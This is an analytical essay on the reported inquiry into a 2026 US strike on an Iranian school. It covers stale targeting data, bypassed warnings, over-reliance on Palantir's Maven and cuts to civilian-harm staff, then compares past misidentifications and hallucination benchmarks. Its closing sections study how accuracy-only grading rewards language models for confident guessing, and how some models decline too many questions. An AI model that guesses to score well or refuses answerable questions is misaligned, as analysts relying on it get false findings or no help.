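According to IBTimes UK's summary, both databases showed that the intelligence on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Aydogan (2026) adds that the platform staff use to develop targets had alerts to verify the information again. A Bulgarian summary, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, reports that a senior officer had to approve any flagged site before it could go on the strike list. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that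 hit the school. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike.

Once President Trump had decided on war, analysts had to rush to update the records of thousands of sites. They began with mobile missile launchers and aircraft, which could hit American forces, and gave fixed sites lower priority. They had not finished when the bombing started, and the data on many of the first targets was more than ten years old.

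This was a sensible way to ration analysts' time, but commanders then bombed some of the low-priority sites on the first day, before their records had been updated. A fixed site that matters too little to check first can usually wait a few days. The argument for not waiting is that the Guard's navy can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and Bloomberg reports that planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That is a much stronger reason to hit boats, missiles and command posts immediately than to hit every building on an old site plan the same morning.

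No published account gives the number of records with a warning, or says whether the school had its own warning or shared one with the base. These details matter for judging the commanders. If nearly every Iranian record had the same warning, an officer could not have used it to work out which of a thousand old entries concealed a school, and officers under pressure tend to click through warnings that appear on everything. The rule requiring a senior officer's approval is meant for this situation, because it makes a particular person decide that an old record is good enough. The inquiry should be able to name the officer who approved the Minab entry and say what he looked at before approving it.

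### What the inquiry reportedly found about Maven

Bloomberg's sources described an accumulation of smaller mistakes rather than a single catastrophic decision. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said this demand left less time to finalise targets. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours listing proposed targets and assessing how each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this work in Maven in several minutes.

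As a rough estimate, if an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare a target's record with a recent image, a basic check of a thousand targets would take 250 hours, or one working day for about 31 people. The full list of candidates was longer, and thorough validation takes far more than 15 minutes. Even so, a military that can strike a thousand targets in a day could have found 31 people, or several times that number, to check the images beforehand.

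The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. The display may be one reason. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, and a user who sees a database entry and a current image on the same screen might easily assume that the program has compared them.

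Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It also said that nothing showed its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts supported its claim about the data, saying that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that military users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

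Palantir's reply is probably correct about the contract, but it does not settle whether anyone had told the users what Maven would not do. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, and some of them keep the software running inside Central Command's headquarters. Bloomberg does not report that any of them promised a check for stale data. But someone at the headquarters evidently knew the program's limits, and some of the officers who depended on it did not. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that Maven lacked an adequate one in February.

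Each party could therefore believe that another was responsible for the check. The Defense Intelligence Agency had marked its data as old and could expect users to verify it. Some users expected Maven to catch problems, while Palantir considered data quality the government's job. A written rule naming the office that must recheck each site would have taken almost no effort and been a better safeguard than any of these assumptions.

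### The missing civilian-harm review

Until 2025 the Pentagon employed about 200 people to reduce civilian casualties. Before a strike, they would map the surrounding area, assess who was likely to be there and propose ways of attacking that were less dangerous to civilians. According to Bloomberg's sources, none of them reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory.

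Hegseth had by then cut this workforce by roughly 90 percent. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command later restored a handful of posts, according to Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supported all the commands, had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of that year, according to The Intercept (2026). The October letter from House members puts the number at seven. An April letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026) says the Pentagon also removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets. Their removal may have mattered more than the overall staff cuts, because they worked where staff write and correct the target record.

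Hegseth defends the cuts by arguing that commanders fight better without bureaucratic constraints, an approach he summed up as "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". But officials on the Joint Staff and at the regional commands told the Pentagon's inspector general that the loss of money and staff increased the risk to American personnel and to the success of missions, The Intercept (2026) reported in May.

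The cuts only partly explain the missing review. The officials Bloomberg cited also blamed a decision to keep the civilian-harm staff out of planning and operations, which would have excluded them whether there were ten of them or one. Bloomberg says it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about the site. It probably would have, because finding schools near a target is central to the job and this one was not hidden. At 15 minutes a site, a first look at a thousand targets would have taken ten people a little over three working days and one person more than six weeks.

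### The government's position

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. It says that the investigation continues and that, in the words of a White House official, "the United States does not target civilians". This responds to an accusation that American forces meant to hit a school, but the reported findings describe a failure to check what the building was.

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Bloomberg, and in early March two officials told Reuters that US responsibility was likely. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The New Republic's *Trump Thought Iran Struck School Based on Report CIA Said Was Wrong* traces this to an early report that the CIA later judged mistaken. By July Trump accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", according to Cohen, but he suggested without evidence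 that images of US missile fragments at the site might be "AI generated".

Central Command assigned the inquiry to a general from outside the command, who submitted his findings in April. Central Command has held them since. Cohen also reports that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency reviews all available intelligence on a strike. Sources called the omission unprecedented for a strike of this importance. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the findings needed further examination because the failures went back years. That reasonably explains some delay, but one of Cohen's sources said both reviews could have run at the same time.

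In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said there were "no updates to announce at this time". A House bill would require the department to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the department could put off that deadline by continuing to describe the inquiry as unfinished. As of early December 2026, the report appeared to be unpublished.

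### How far to trust the leaks

No news organisation has published the Minab inquiry or quoted at length from it, so "leaked inquiry" is a loose description. Reporters have spoken to people who know its contents. By contrast, CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* draws on a heavily redacted copy of a nearly 400-page report about an attack in the same war that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. CBS reporters could compare the Army's conclusions with the evidence it cited and with what survivors told them. For Minab, readers have only what officials chose to mention, and those officials told Bloomberg that they could not share everything.

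Inside sources are still valuable. Investigators interviewed the service members involved in the strike, and outsiders have no other way to learn what those people expected of their software. Others can check what the sources say about physical facts. The outdated label is the best-supported part of the story, since satellite images show when the site changed and officials gave the same explanation to several news organisations in March, including The Washington Post (2026).

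The evidence is weaker for the claim that warnings were bypassed, which depends on CNN's three sources, and weaker still for the claim that staff relied too much on Maven. Bloomberg says "some" staff did, which could mean three people or a whole section, and nobody has published the standard investigators used to judge the reliance excessive. A log of who opened the Minab record, and for how long, would settle much of this.

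The leaks are least useful for deciding how much each cause contributed. Almost everyone who talks about the inquiry has a reason to stress a particular cause. Officers at Central Command might prefer to blame old data from another agency or a contractor's program, officials who opposed the staffing cuts will mention the cuts, and Palantir has a product to defend. Their statements may still be true, and several causes can be real at once. But the officials who spoke may not weigh the causes as the written report does, and CNN and Bloomberg may have spoken to some of the same people.

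### How much of the failure belongs to AI

No published account says that a chatbot identified the school as a target or that any software malfunctioned. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a human mistake was more likely. They said that Claude, which worked with Maven, helped intelligence officers find points of interest but did not directly create targets. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that former military officials blamed humans, not AI.

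The September account of heavy reliance on Maven does not contradict them, because a program can work as designed while its users rely on it for something it does not do.

Maven may also have affected the site's place on the list. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that commanders can use the system to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. A Revolutionary Guard label would presumably raise a building's rank. Bloomberg writes that the school site "emerged" as a recommended target for the first day, but doesn't say whether a person or the program recommended it. Just Security had warned in March that such software might have "laundered" the old classification by making it look like fresh analysis. This is plausible, and the report that staff expected Maven to catch outdated data somewhat supports it, but nobody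 has yet shown that an officer trusted the Minab entry more because Maven displayed it.

The software's speed is a stronger link to the strike. Without a tool that cut list-making from hours to minutes, commanders might have attacked fewer sites on the first day and left a low-priority building for later. But a July letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026) refers to preselected lists of Iranian targets, so the site may have been on a list well before anyone used Maven that February.

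The strike could still have happened without Maven, because the old label, the unread note and the rush for targets would all have remained. If the label had been corrected, the site would almost certainly have stayed off the list, however much anyone trusted the software. Most of the failure therefore lies in the data and with the commanders who approved targets based on it. AI contributed by making the pace possible and by giving some staff the false impression that something was checking the records.

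CNN's account makes even that second contribution look smaller. If senior commanders had already set aside warnings that the data was old, they might have set aside an alert from Maven too. Perhaps the commanders saw the warnings and the staff below them did not, or perhaps the alerts in the databases never appeared on Maven's screens. A better program could help staff who never saw a warning, but it would do little to stop a commander who saw one and went ahead.

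The chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship apparently had no support in its sources, but the claim about the school had an official source, which had probably been right in 2013. Requiring citations might have exposed an invented cargo, but it would not have caught the error about the school, because that claim could cite the Defense Intelligence Agency. Even a language model that never hallucinated would have identified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility if it had been given only the agency's record. Officials seem to have cleared the ship by reading reports they already had, whereas clearing the school required someone to notice the date on the record and look at a recent photograph.

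## The record of earlier misidentifications, with and without AI

Armed forces misidentified cargoes, cars and aircraft long before analysts could use chatbots, so the errors of 2026 are not enough on their own to show that AI has made identification worse. Earlier cases help because people did all the interpreting in some of them and software did part of it in others.

### The Yinhe, 1993

In July 1993 US intelligence agencies concluded that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was carrying thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, both ingredients of poison gas, to Iran. In an interview excerpted by van Heijst (2018), John Tkacik, then the lead China analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, recalled that he and his colleagues had considered it "solid gold intelligence". The report reached the White House, and the national security adviser, Anthony Lake, was rumored to be planning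 to stop the ship on the high seas.

The government has never published the evidence. Its spokesman cited only "a number of credible sources", according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, and the Clinton Library says most of the presidential records on the case remain closed. Tkacik describes one attempt to confirm the charge. Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the manifest, bound for the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas. The containers stood too close together for anyone to open its doors, so the officers only shone torches into the hold. When China later denied the charge, American officials believed the manifest supported them, although it proved only that the container was on board.

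After a 24-day standoff, China agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Inspectors searched the suspect container first and found toys and ballpoint pens. They searched the rest of the ship's 600 containers and found no trace of the chemicals. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that China demanded an apology and $13 million in damages. The State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate".

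The search proved that the chemicals were not aboard in Dammam, but nobody has established why the intelligence was wrong. Some American officials insisted that the crew had secretly unloaded or dumped them. Di Hua, a researcher at Stanford, argued that the chemicals had been on the ship's initial manifest and that Chinese customs had stopped them. If so, the sources had accurately described a plan that later changed, much as the military label on the Minab school had once been accurate. Tkacik said his side never worked out whether China had set a trap or a container had failed to reach the right place. He was speaking eight years later, and some of his dates don't fit other accounts, so his smaller details may be unreliable.

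One senior official told the Los Angeles Times, "I don't give a good goddamn whether it was on the ship or not." He cared instead that other countries saw the United States act. Better intelligence would have done little to restrain an official who thought that way.

### The white Corolla in Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An attack at the airport three days earlier had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. According to a briefing by General Kenneth McKenzie (U.S. Central Command, 2021), American commanders received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further threats in the 36 hours before the strike. They were repeatedly warned that the next attack would involve a white Corolla.

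As many as six drones were watching a compound that the command linked to the Afghan branch of Islamic State. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived, and the men in it collected a bag. American forces followed the car for eight hours. In the afternoon they saw men loading the boot with what they took to be explosives, and at 4:51 p.m. the car pulled into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. A missile hit it two minutes later, and the large fireball seemed to confirm that the car had held a bomb.

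The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American food charity and had spent the day on errands. Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021) describes how reporters from The New York Times and The Washington Post found evidence against the official account. They obtained security-camera footage of the loading, and a guard told them he had filled the containers with water himself. They could find no signs of a second explosion, which would probably have brought down walls and torn up plants. On 17 September McKenzie accepted that the strike had been a mistake. He said the fireball had most likely come from a propane tank behind the car.

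Some of the intelligence behind the Kabul strike was correct, and attackers fired rockets at the airport from the suspect compound the next day. The Air Force inspector general, Sami Said, concluded that analysts had gone wrong in tying the intelligence to one particular house and car, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. After that, confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) contributed much to the error. Because the attack three days earlier had involved a computer bag, a man handing one over looked sinister. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objects that driving a common car, passing on a bag and filling water bottles in a city short of water could hardly confirm anything.

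Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this objection precise:

odds of a threat after a sign = odds before × P(sign | attacker) ÷ P(sign | innocent driver)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 50 cars stopping at the compound belongs to an attacker, which gives odds of 1 to 49. A white Corolla is nine times as likely for an attacker, given the warning. A bag doubles the odds, and containers in the boot triple them. Multiplying 9, 2 and 3 gives 54, so the odds become 54 to 49, or a probability of about 52 percent. An analyst who forgets how often innocent people load containers might treat that last sign as multiplying the odds by 30 instead of 3. He would then arrive at 92 percent from exactly the same pictures. (The sum also assumes that the signs are independent.)

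McKenzie said that this "was not a rushed strike", but also that urgent threats had left no time to study the car's normal pattern of life. Both statements can be true. The team had eight hours, but apparently nobody in it had the job of arguing that the driver was innocent. After his inquiry, Said recommended a procedure for making that argument. The support teams operating the drones could add context only through a secure chat. Said also found evidence of a child in the footage from two minutes before the launch. His inquiry found no violation of law, according to the summary in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021).

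### USS Vincennes: correct data, wrong reading

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner, which was climbing, for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

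The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the radar data was accurate. The crew misidentified the airliner as an F-14 because of a reading from separate equipment, which receives the identification signals aircraft transmit. An operator had set this equipment to look at the area around the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the aircraft he had selected. He picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and they attributed it to the airliner, which was not sending it. The reading was probably genuine and may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

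The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The ship's tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily, to more than 13,000 feet when the captain fired. Yet in the last half-minute or so before his decision, a petty officer repeatedly called out, and was eventually yelling, that it was descending, although his console must have shown it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists raised the possibility of "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of a story rejects data that do not fit. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed on the report without looking at his own console, which showed the correct altitude. The large screens that the captain relied on could not display altitude in real time.

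Senior officers disagreed about how much the report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who was reviewing the conduct of his own service, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unknown aircraft from a military airfield was closing on his ship and ignoring warnings. Crist has the better argument. The captain had held his fire at 20 miles because he lacked supporting electronic evidence, so he was still open to persuasion minutes before the launch, and a glance at the altitude reading could have given him a reason to wait.

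Crowe also pointed out that the makers of Aegis had never advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. After the 290 deaths, he recommended a modest change to the main screen so that it would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

### The Patriot shootdowns: wrong label, accepted

Unlike Aegis, the US Army's Patriot missile system had a computer that classified the objects it tracked. It used programmed rules based on each object's speed, height and path, rather than the machine learning in today's classifiers. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members.

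The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The programmed criteria for that class were very broad, and the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising general types of threat and had included little on spotting false alarms.

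On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified it as a missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 had fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005. It described the operating procedure as largely automatic and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That policy makes sense against a ballistic missile, since hesitation can kill everyone in the target area. But it also meant that a soldier who approved a launch was mostly repeating what the computer had displayed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, therefore only partly explains why these soldiers deferred to the machine, since the Army had taught them to do so.

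### Lavender: thousands of names

Newer systems identify individual people as targets. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described an Israeli system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that it scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said the army approved its use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. They also said that some personnel spent around 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

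The Israeli military denied this, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts differ more about how people used the software than about the software itself, since a database that combines sources could also produce a ranked list. The six officers' descriptions of their own work are substantial evidence, particularly about how long a review took. But the officers are anonymous, the magazine is a severe critic of the war, and nobody outside the military has been able to compare their account with a log of approvals.

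If 90 percent of the 37,000 people marked really were militants, about 3,700 were not. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, so such a system would have wrongly marked only about one in 600 of those who were not militants. A tool can be right about almost every innocent person and still produce thousands of false positives when the base rate, the share of real threats among everyone examined, is low.

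The reported check, which was to confirm the target's sex, could catch few of these misidentifications. It would reveal a mistake if the system had marked a woman, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The officers also described men whom the system marked because they shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one, and the check would not have caught those mistakes.

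One officer defended Lavender by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since grief and anger distort judgement. But the army has not published how often its analysts were wrong when they compiled lists without Lavender, which is the information needed to test it.

### Maven against human analysts

In February 2024 Bloomberg reported figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, an early user of Maven, that compare soldiers with the system on one narrow task. The soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. A targeting officer in the corps said he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it, or one every two minutes.

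These figures are dated because image recognition has improved and Maven in 2026 uses different models. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published a newer comparison, so the public cannot tell whether the gap has closed or reversed. The figures also concern tanks, which are easier to recognize than many other targets.

How a unit divides the work may matter as much as the scores. Suppose the scores mean that analysts find 84 percent of real tanks and the software finds 60 percent, and that their mistakes are independent. If both examine every image, they miss only 0.16 × 0.40, or about 6 percent, of the tanks. Having the analyst check only what the software picks out saves the most time, but together they then find 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50 percent, far fewer than the analyst would find alone. In practice, both would struggle with the same camouflage and snow, so the benefit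 of a double search would be smaller than this calculation suggests.

### Whether AI would reduce human error

| Case | What people or software misidentified | Data or reading at fault | Check available | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yinhe, 1993 | Ordinary goods as chemical-weapon ingredients | Unknown, perhaps outdated intelligence | Opening the container | Worked, but only after 24 days |
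| Kabul, 2021 | Water as explosives | Reading | Eight hours of watching, and supporting teams | Nobody argued the innocent explanation |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Climbing airliner as diving fighter | Reading, though the fighter's signal was probably real | A second officer with his own console | He did not look at it |
| Patriot, 2003 | Allied jets as missiles | Software's classification | Operator's approval | Training to trust the software, and about a minute to decide in the Tornado case |
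| Lavender, from 2023 (disputed) | Civilians as militants | Software's classification | Officer's approval | About 20 seconds, spent mainly on the target's sex |

The Vincennes seems to be the strongest case for AI. A tired and frightened man misread a number that the computer displayed correctly, and a simple automatic message that the aircraft was climbing would have shown his error. In Kabul, a program that detects people in video could conceivably have picked out the child. Software also does not get tired after watching a car for eight hours or want to avenge comrades.

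But those gains are in detecting objects, and several of the worst errors came from misinterpreting evidence. The watchers in Kabul saw the containers clearly but misjudged what was in them. The Yinhe's cargo was out of sight behind a steel door, and a program given the same intelligence reports would have had no better evidence than Tkacik did. It might have done worse, since a system built to find patterns could also have linked the Corolla, the compound and the bag, as the watchers in Kabul did.

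Software also introduces errors of its own. The soldiers in Kabul misjudged one car, whereas a bad rule in a classifier applies to everything the system examines. A flaw in Lavender could have affected thousands of people, when an individual analyst might have made the same mistake only a few times. However, engineers can correct a bad rule everywhere at once, as the Army could by narrowing Patriot's criteria, while no single change can correct the mistakes of tired petty officers. Engineers have to find the flaw first, and in 2003 the Army found Patriot's through the deaths of allied airmen.

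AI prevents some human errors and adds new ones, and the balance depends on the task. I expect it to help most where the answer is visible in the data and a person under stress is likely to misread it, and least in identifying the contents of a container or the purpose of a building. In all the cases except the Yinhe, the person who could have stopped the error approved it without checking the claim against an independent source, and having a machine make the claim instead of a person would not add that check.

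### Why the failures give no error rate

None of this shows how often people or machines are wrong, because both the number of errors and the number of attempts are missing for field identifications.

The errors that become public are not a representative sample. The Kabul strike, for example, hit a capital full of journalists. Gnych and Purkiss (2021), writing for Airwars, called for a review of hundreds of other events in which US action had probably killed civilians. The New York Times later obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon reports of civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria and found hundreds of deaths missing from them, according to WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*. So even the record of human error, which people would like to compare AI against, is badly incomplete. One strike is also too little evidence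 for The Intercept's (2021) conclusion after Kabul that the evidence behind fatal strikes is "often razor thin", though that may be true.

Correct identifications attract less attention than mistakes, and missed threats seldom enter the record. The Los Angeles Times' *Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China* reports that some months after the Yinhe affair, American officials said they had found banned chemicals on another ship with cargo from China, and this time China agreed with the finding. Anyone who knew only about the Yinhe would think worse of American cargo intelligence than the two cases together justify.

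The error rate can also change greatly with the choice of denominator. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 allied sorties in the 2003 campaign and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot batteries engaged. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one per 20,000 sorties but 18 percent of the 11 engagements. The rate per sortie is more useful to a pilot judging his own risk, although many flights never came near a battery. A soldier deciding whether to approve a launch should give more weight to the 18 percent, because it comes closer to the chance that the object on his screen is a friend.

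A fair comparison would take a random sample of identifications, including the many that led to no operation, and have investigators establish what each object was without knowing whether a person or a program had labelled it. The hand check of several hundred Lavender names is the closest thing to this in the public record, but outsiders do not know how staff chose the names or what they counted as correct.

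## Tests of language models on identification and source reading

Researchers can measure a language model's error rate in laboratory tests but not from field records, because nobody counts the attempts in the field. They ask the model a fixed set of questions, compare its answers with known correct ones, and divide the number of errors by the number of questions. But the questions seldom resemble an analyst's. Most tests cover published facts, and hardly any use intercepts or shipping papers.

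### How a manifest line becomes a false finding

Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot whether a freighter is carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The chatbot retrieves the manifest, some intercepts and a few open-source articles. The manifest lines below are invented examples.

A chatbot may guess what an unexplained reference means. If a line reads "14 crates, ref. QX-2207" and no retrieved document explains the reference, the right answer is that the contents are unknown. But after the words "QX-2207 is a", a product name may well be a more probable continuation than a statement that the contents are unknown. Once the model has produced "high-speed", the next words have to fit that too, and it may finish with "centrifuge drive".

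A model can confuse items that have similar codes or names. "Valve assembly, TR-410B" is an ordinary part, but an export-control list has an entry for the TR-401B. Retrieval may return that entry as a close match, because the codes differ only in the order of two digits. The model then describes the ordinary valve in the words of the control list. The same error can happen with ships and companies whose names have several spellings.

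A chatbot can also link unrelated documents. If a manifest lists Orchid Trading as the consignee, and two men in an intercept discuss a buyer they call Orchid, who wants "the special parts", the chatbot might connect the two because of the shared word alone. An analyst would need more evidence, such as a shared address or telephone number.

When the documents omit a detail, the model may supply it from its training data. For example, "Aluminium tube, 6 tonnes" gives no alloy, diameter or purpose. The training data probably contains a lot about aluminium tubes, including those that US officials said in 2002 Iraq wanted for centrifuges, a claim that later proved wrong. The model can present details from that text as if they described this cargo. These errors are hard to spot because the details are often true of some other shipment.

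A leading question has a similar effect. If the line reads "Vacuum pumps, 20 units" and the analyst asks which centrifuge plant the pumps are for, the model is more likely to name a plant because the question assumes there is one.

Summaries can lose caveats. In the cargo description "Machine parts, shipper's load and count", the last phrase means the carrier has not checked the contents. A summary that reads "the ship is carrying machine parts" presents the shipper's claim as fact. This error would clear a ship that should stay under suspicion.

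Finally, a citation may not support the claim. The chatbot writes that the carbon fibre is of the grade used in centrifuges, and cites the manifest line "Carbon fibre, 3 pallets". A hurried reader may see that the line mentions carbon fibre and not notice that it gives no grade.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces guessing to how developers train and grade models. In initial training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn spelling, which follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

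Their proof compares writing with a yes-or-no task, in which a classifier has to say whether a given statement is valid. Anything that reliably wrote only valid statements could also do the sorting, so writing is at least as hard. Leaving out some correction terms, which are usually small, the result is:

share of generated statements that are wrong ≥ 2 × share of statements the classifier mislabels

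When no pattern separates true statements from false ones, a classifier can't reliably tell them apart, and a language model generating such statements will also make errors. For arbitrary facts, the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contained no mistakes. The contents of a particular container are also an arbitrary fact, because no pattern in other texts reveals them.

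Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the usual tests undermine this effort by rewarding guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who select models by these scores end up with models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

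OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent. Grading only on the share of correct answers ranks o4-mini higher, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

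Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model with 60 percent confidence can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so it should abstain. At 80 percent it can expect 0.2 points and should answer. Under this penalty, GPT-5-thinking-mini would have scored −56 on every hundred SimpleQA questions and o4-mini −201, so a program that declined every question would have beaten both.

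A commander could set the threshold t according to the consequences of true and false reports. If a false report of nuclear cargo does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, t should be 0.9. But a model that declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 90 percent will give no warning about some ships that do carry weapons.

Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer helps only partly. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but all four still scored below zero when it was equivalent to 3 or 9 points.

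The argument is convincing about the direction of the incentive but does not establish its size. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI in 2025, and an explanation that blames the whole field's tests suits a developer. Developers can also train models to abstain regardless of what the leaderboards reward, as OpenAI evidently did between o4-mini and its successor.

### Factual recall with permission to abstain

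In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe a test that penalises errors, which they built for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 subjects, including law, health, business and engineering. The model gets no documents or search tool and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades the answers. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

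Scores have risen quickly since then. The table adds figures from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* and from three Artificial Analysis sources: results published in April 2026, its September page *AA-Omniscience*, and a harder edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The percentages wrong are calculated from the published scores.

| Date of results | Most accurate model | Right | Wrong | Highest net score |
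|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5, level with Grok 4 | 39% | 49% | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 40% | 13 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| November 2026, harder questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

Newer models err much less often on this task. The most accurate model's share of wrong answers fell by more than half in a year, even though the last edition of the test dropped the questions that most models could answer.

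The most accurate model may not be the safest for an analyst. Of the questions Claude Fable 5.1 did not answer correctly in November, it got about 69 percent wrong and declined or partly answered the rest. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the share wrong was 11 percent. If that figure and Carbon's net score come from the same setting, Carbon got about 59 percent of all questions right and 5 percent wrong. With a penalty of 3 points for each error, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. A military office that chose by accuracy alone would pick Fable, which gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Carbon.

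Models can also decline to answer too often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models to describe people, places and other entities. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave a correct description 38.8 percent of the time, but Llama declined more often and was wrong 30 percent of the time, compared with 58.7 percent for Gemma. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of all questions. An analyst who gets "I don't know" half the time may stop using the tool, or rephrase the question until it produces an answer.

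### Reading supplied documents

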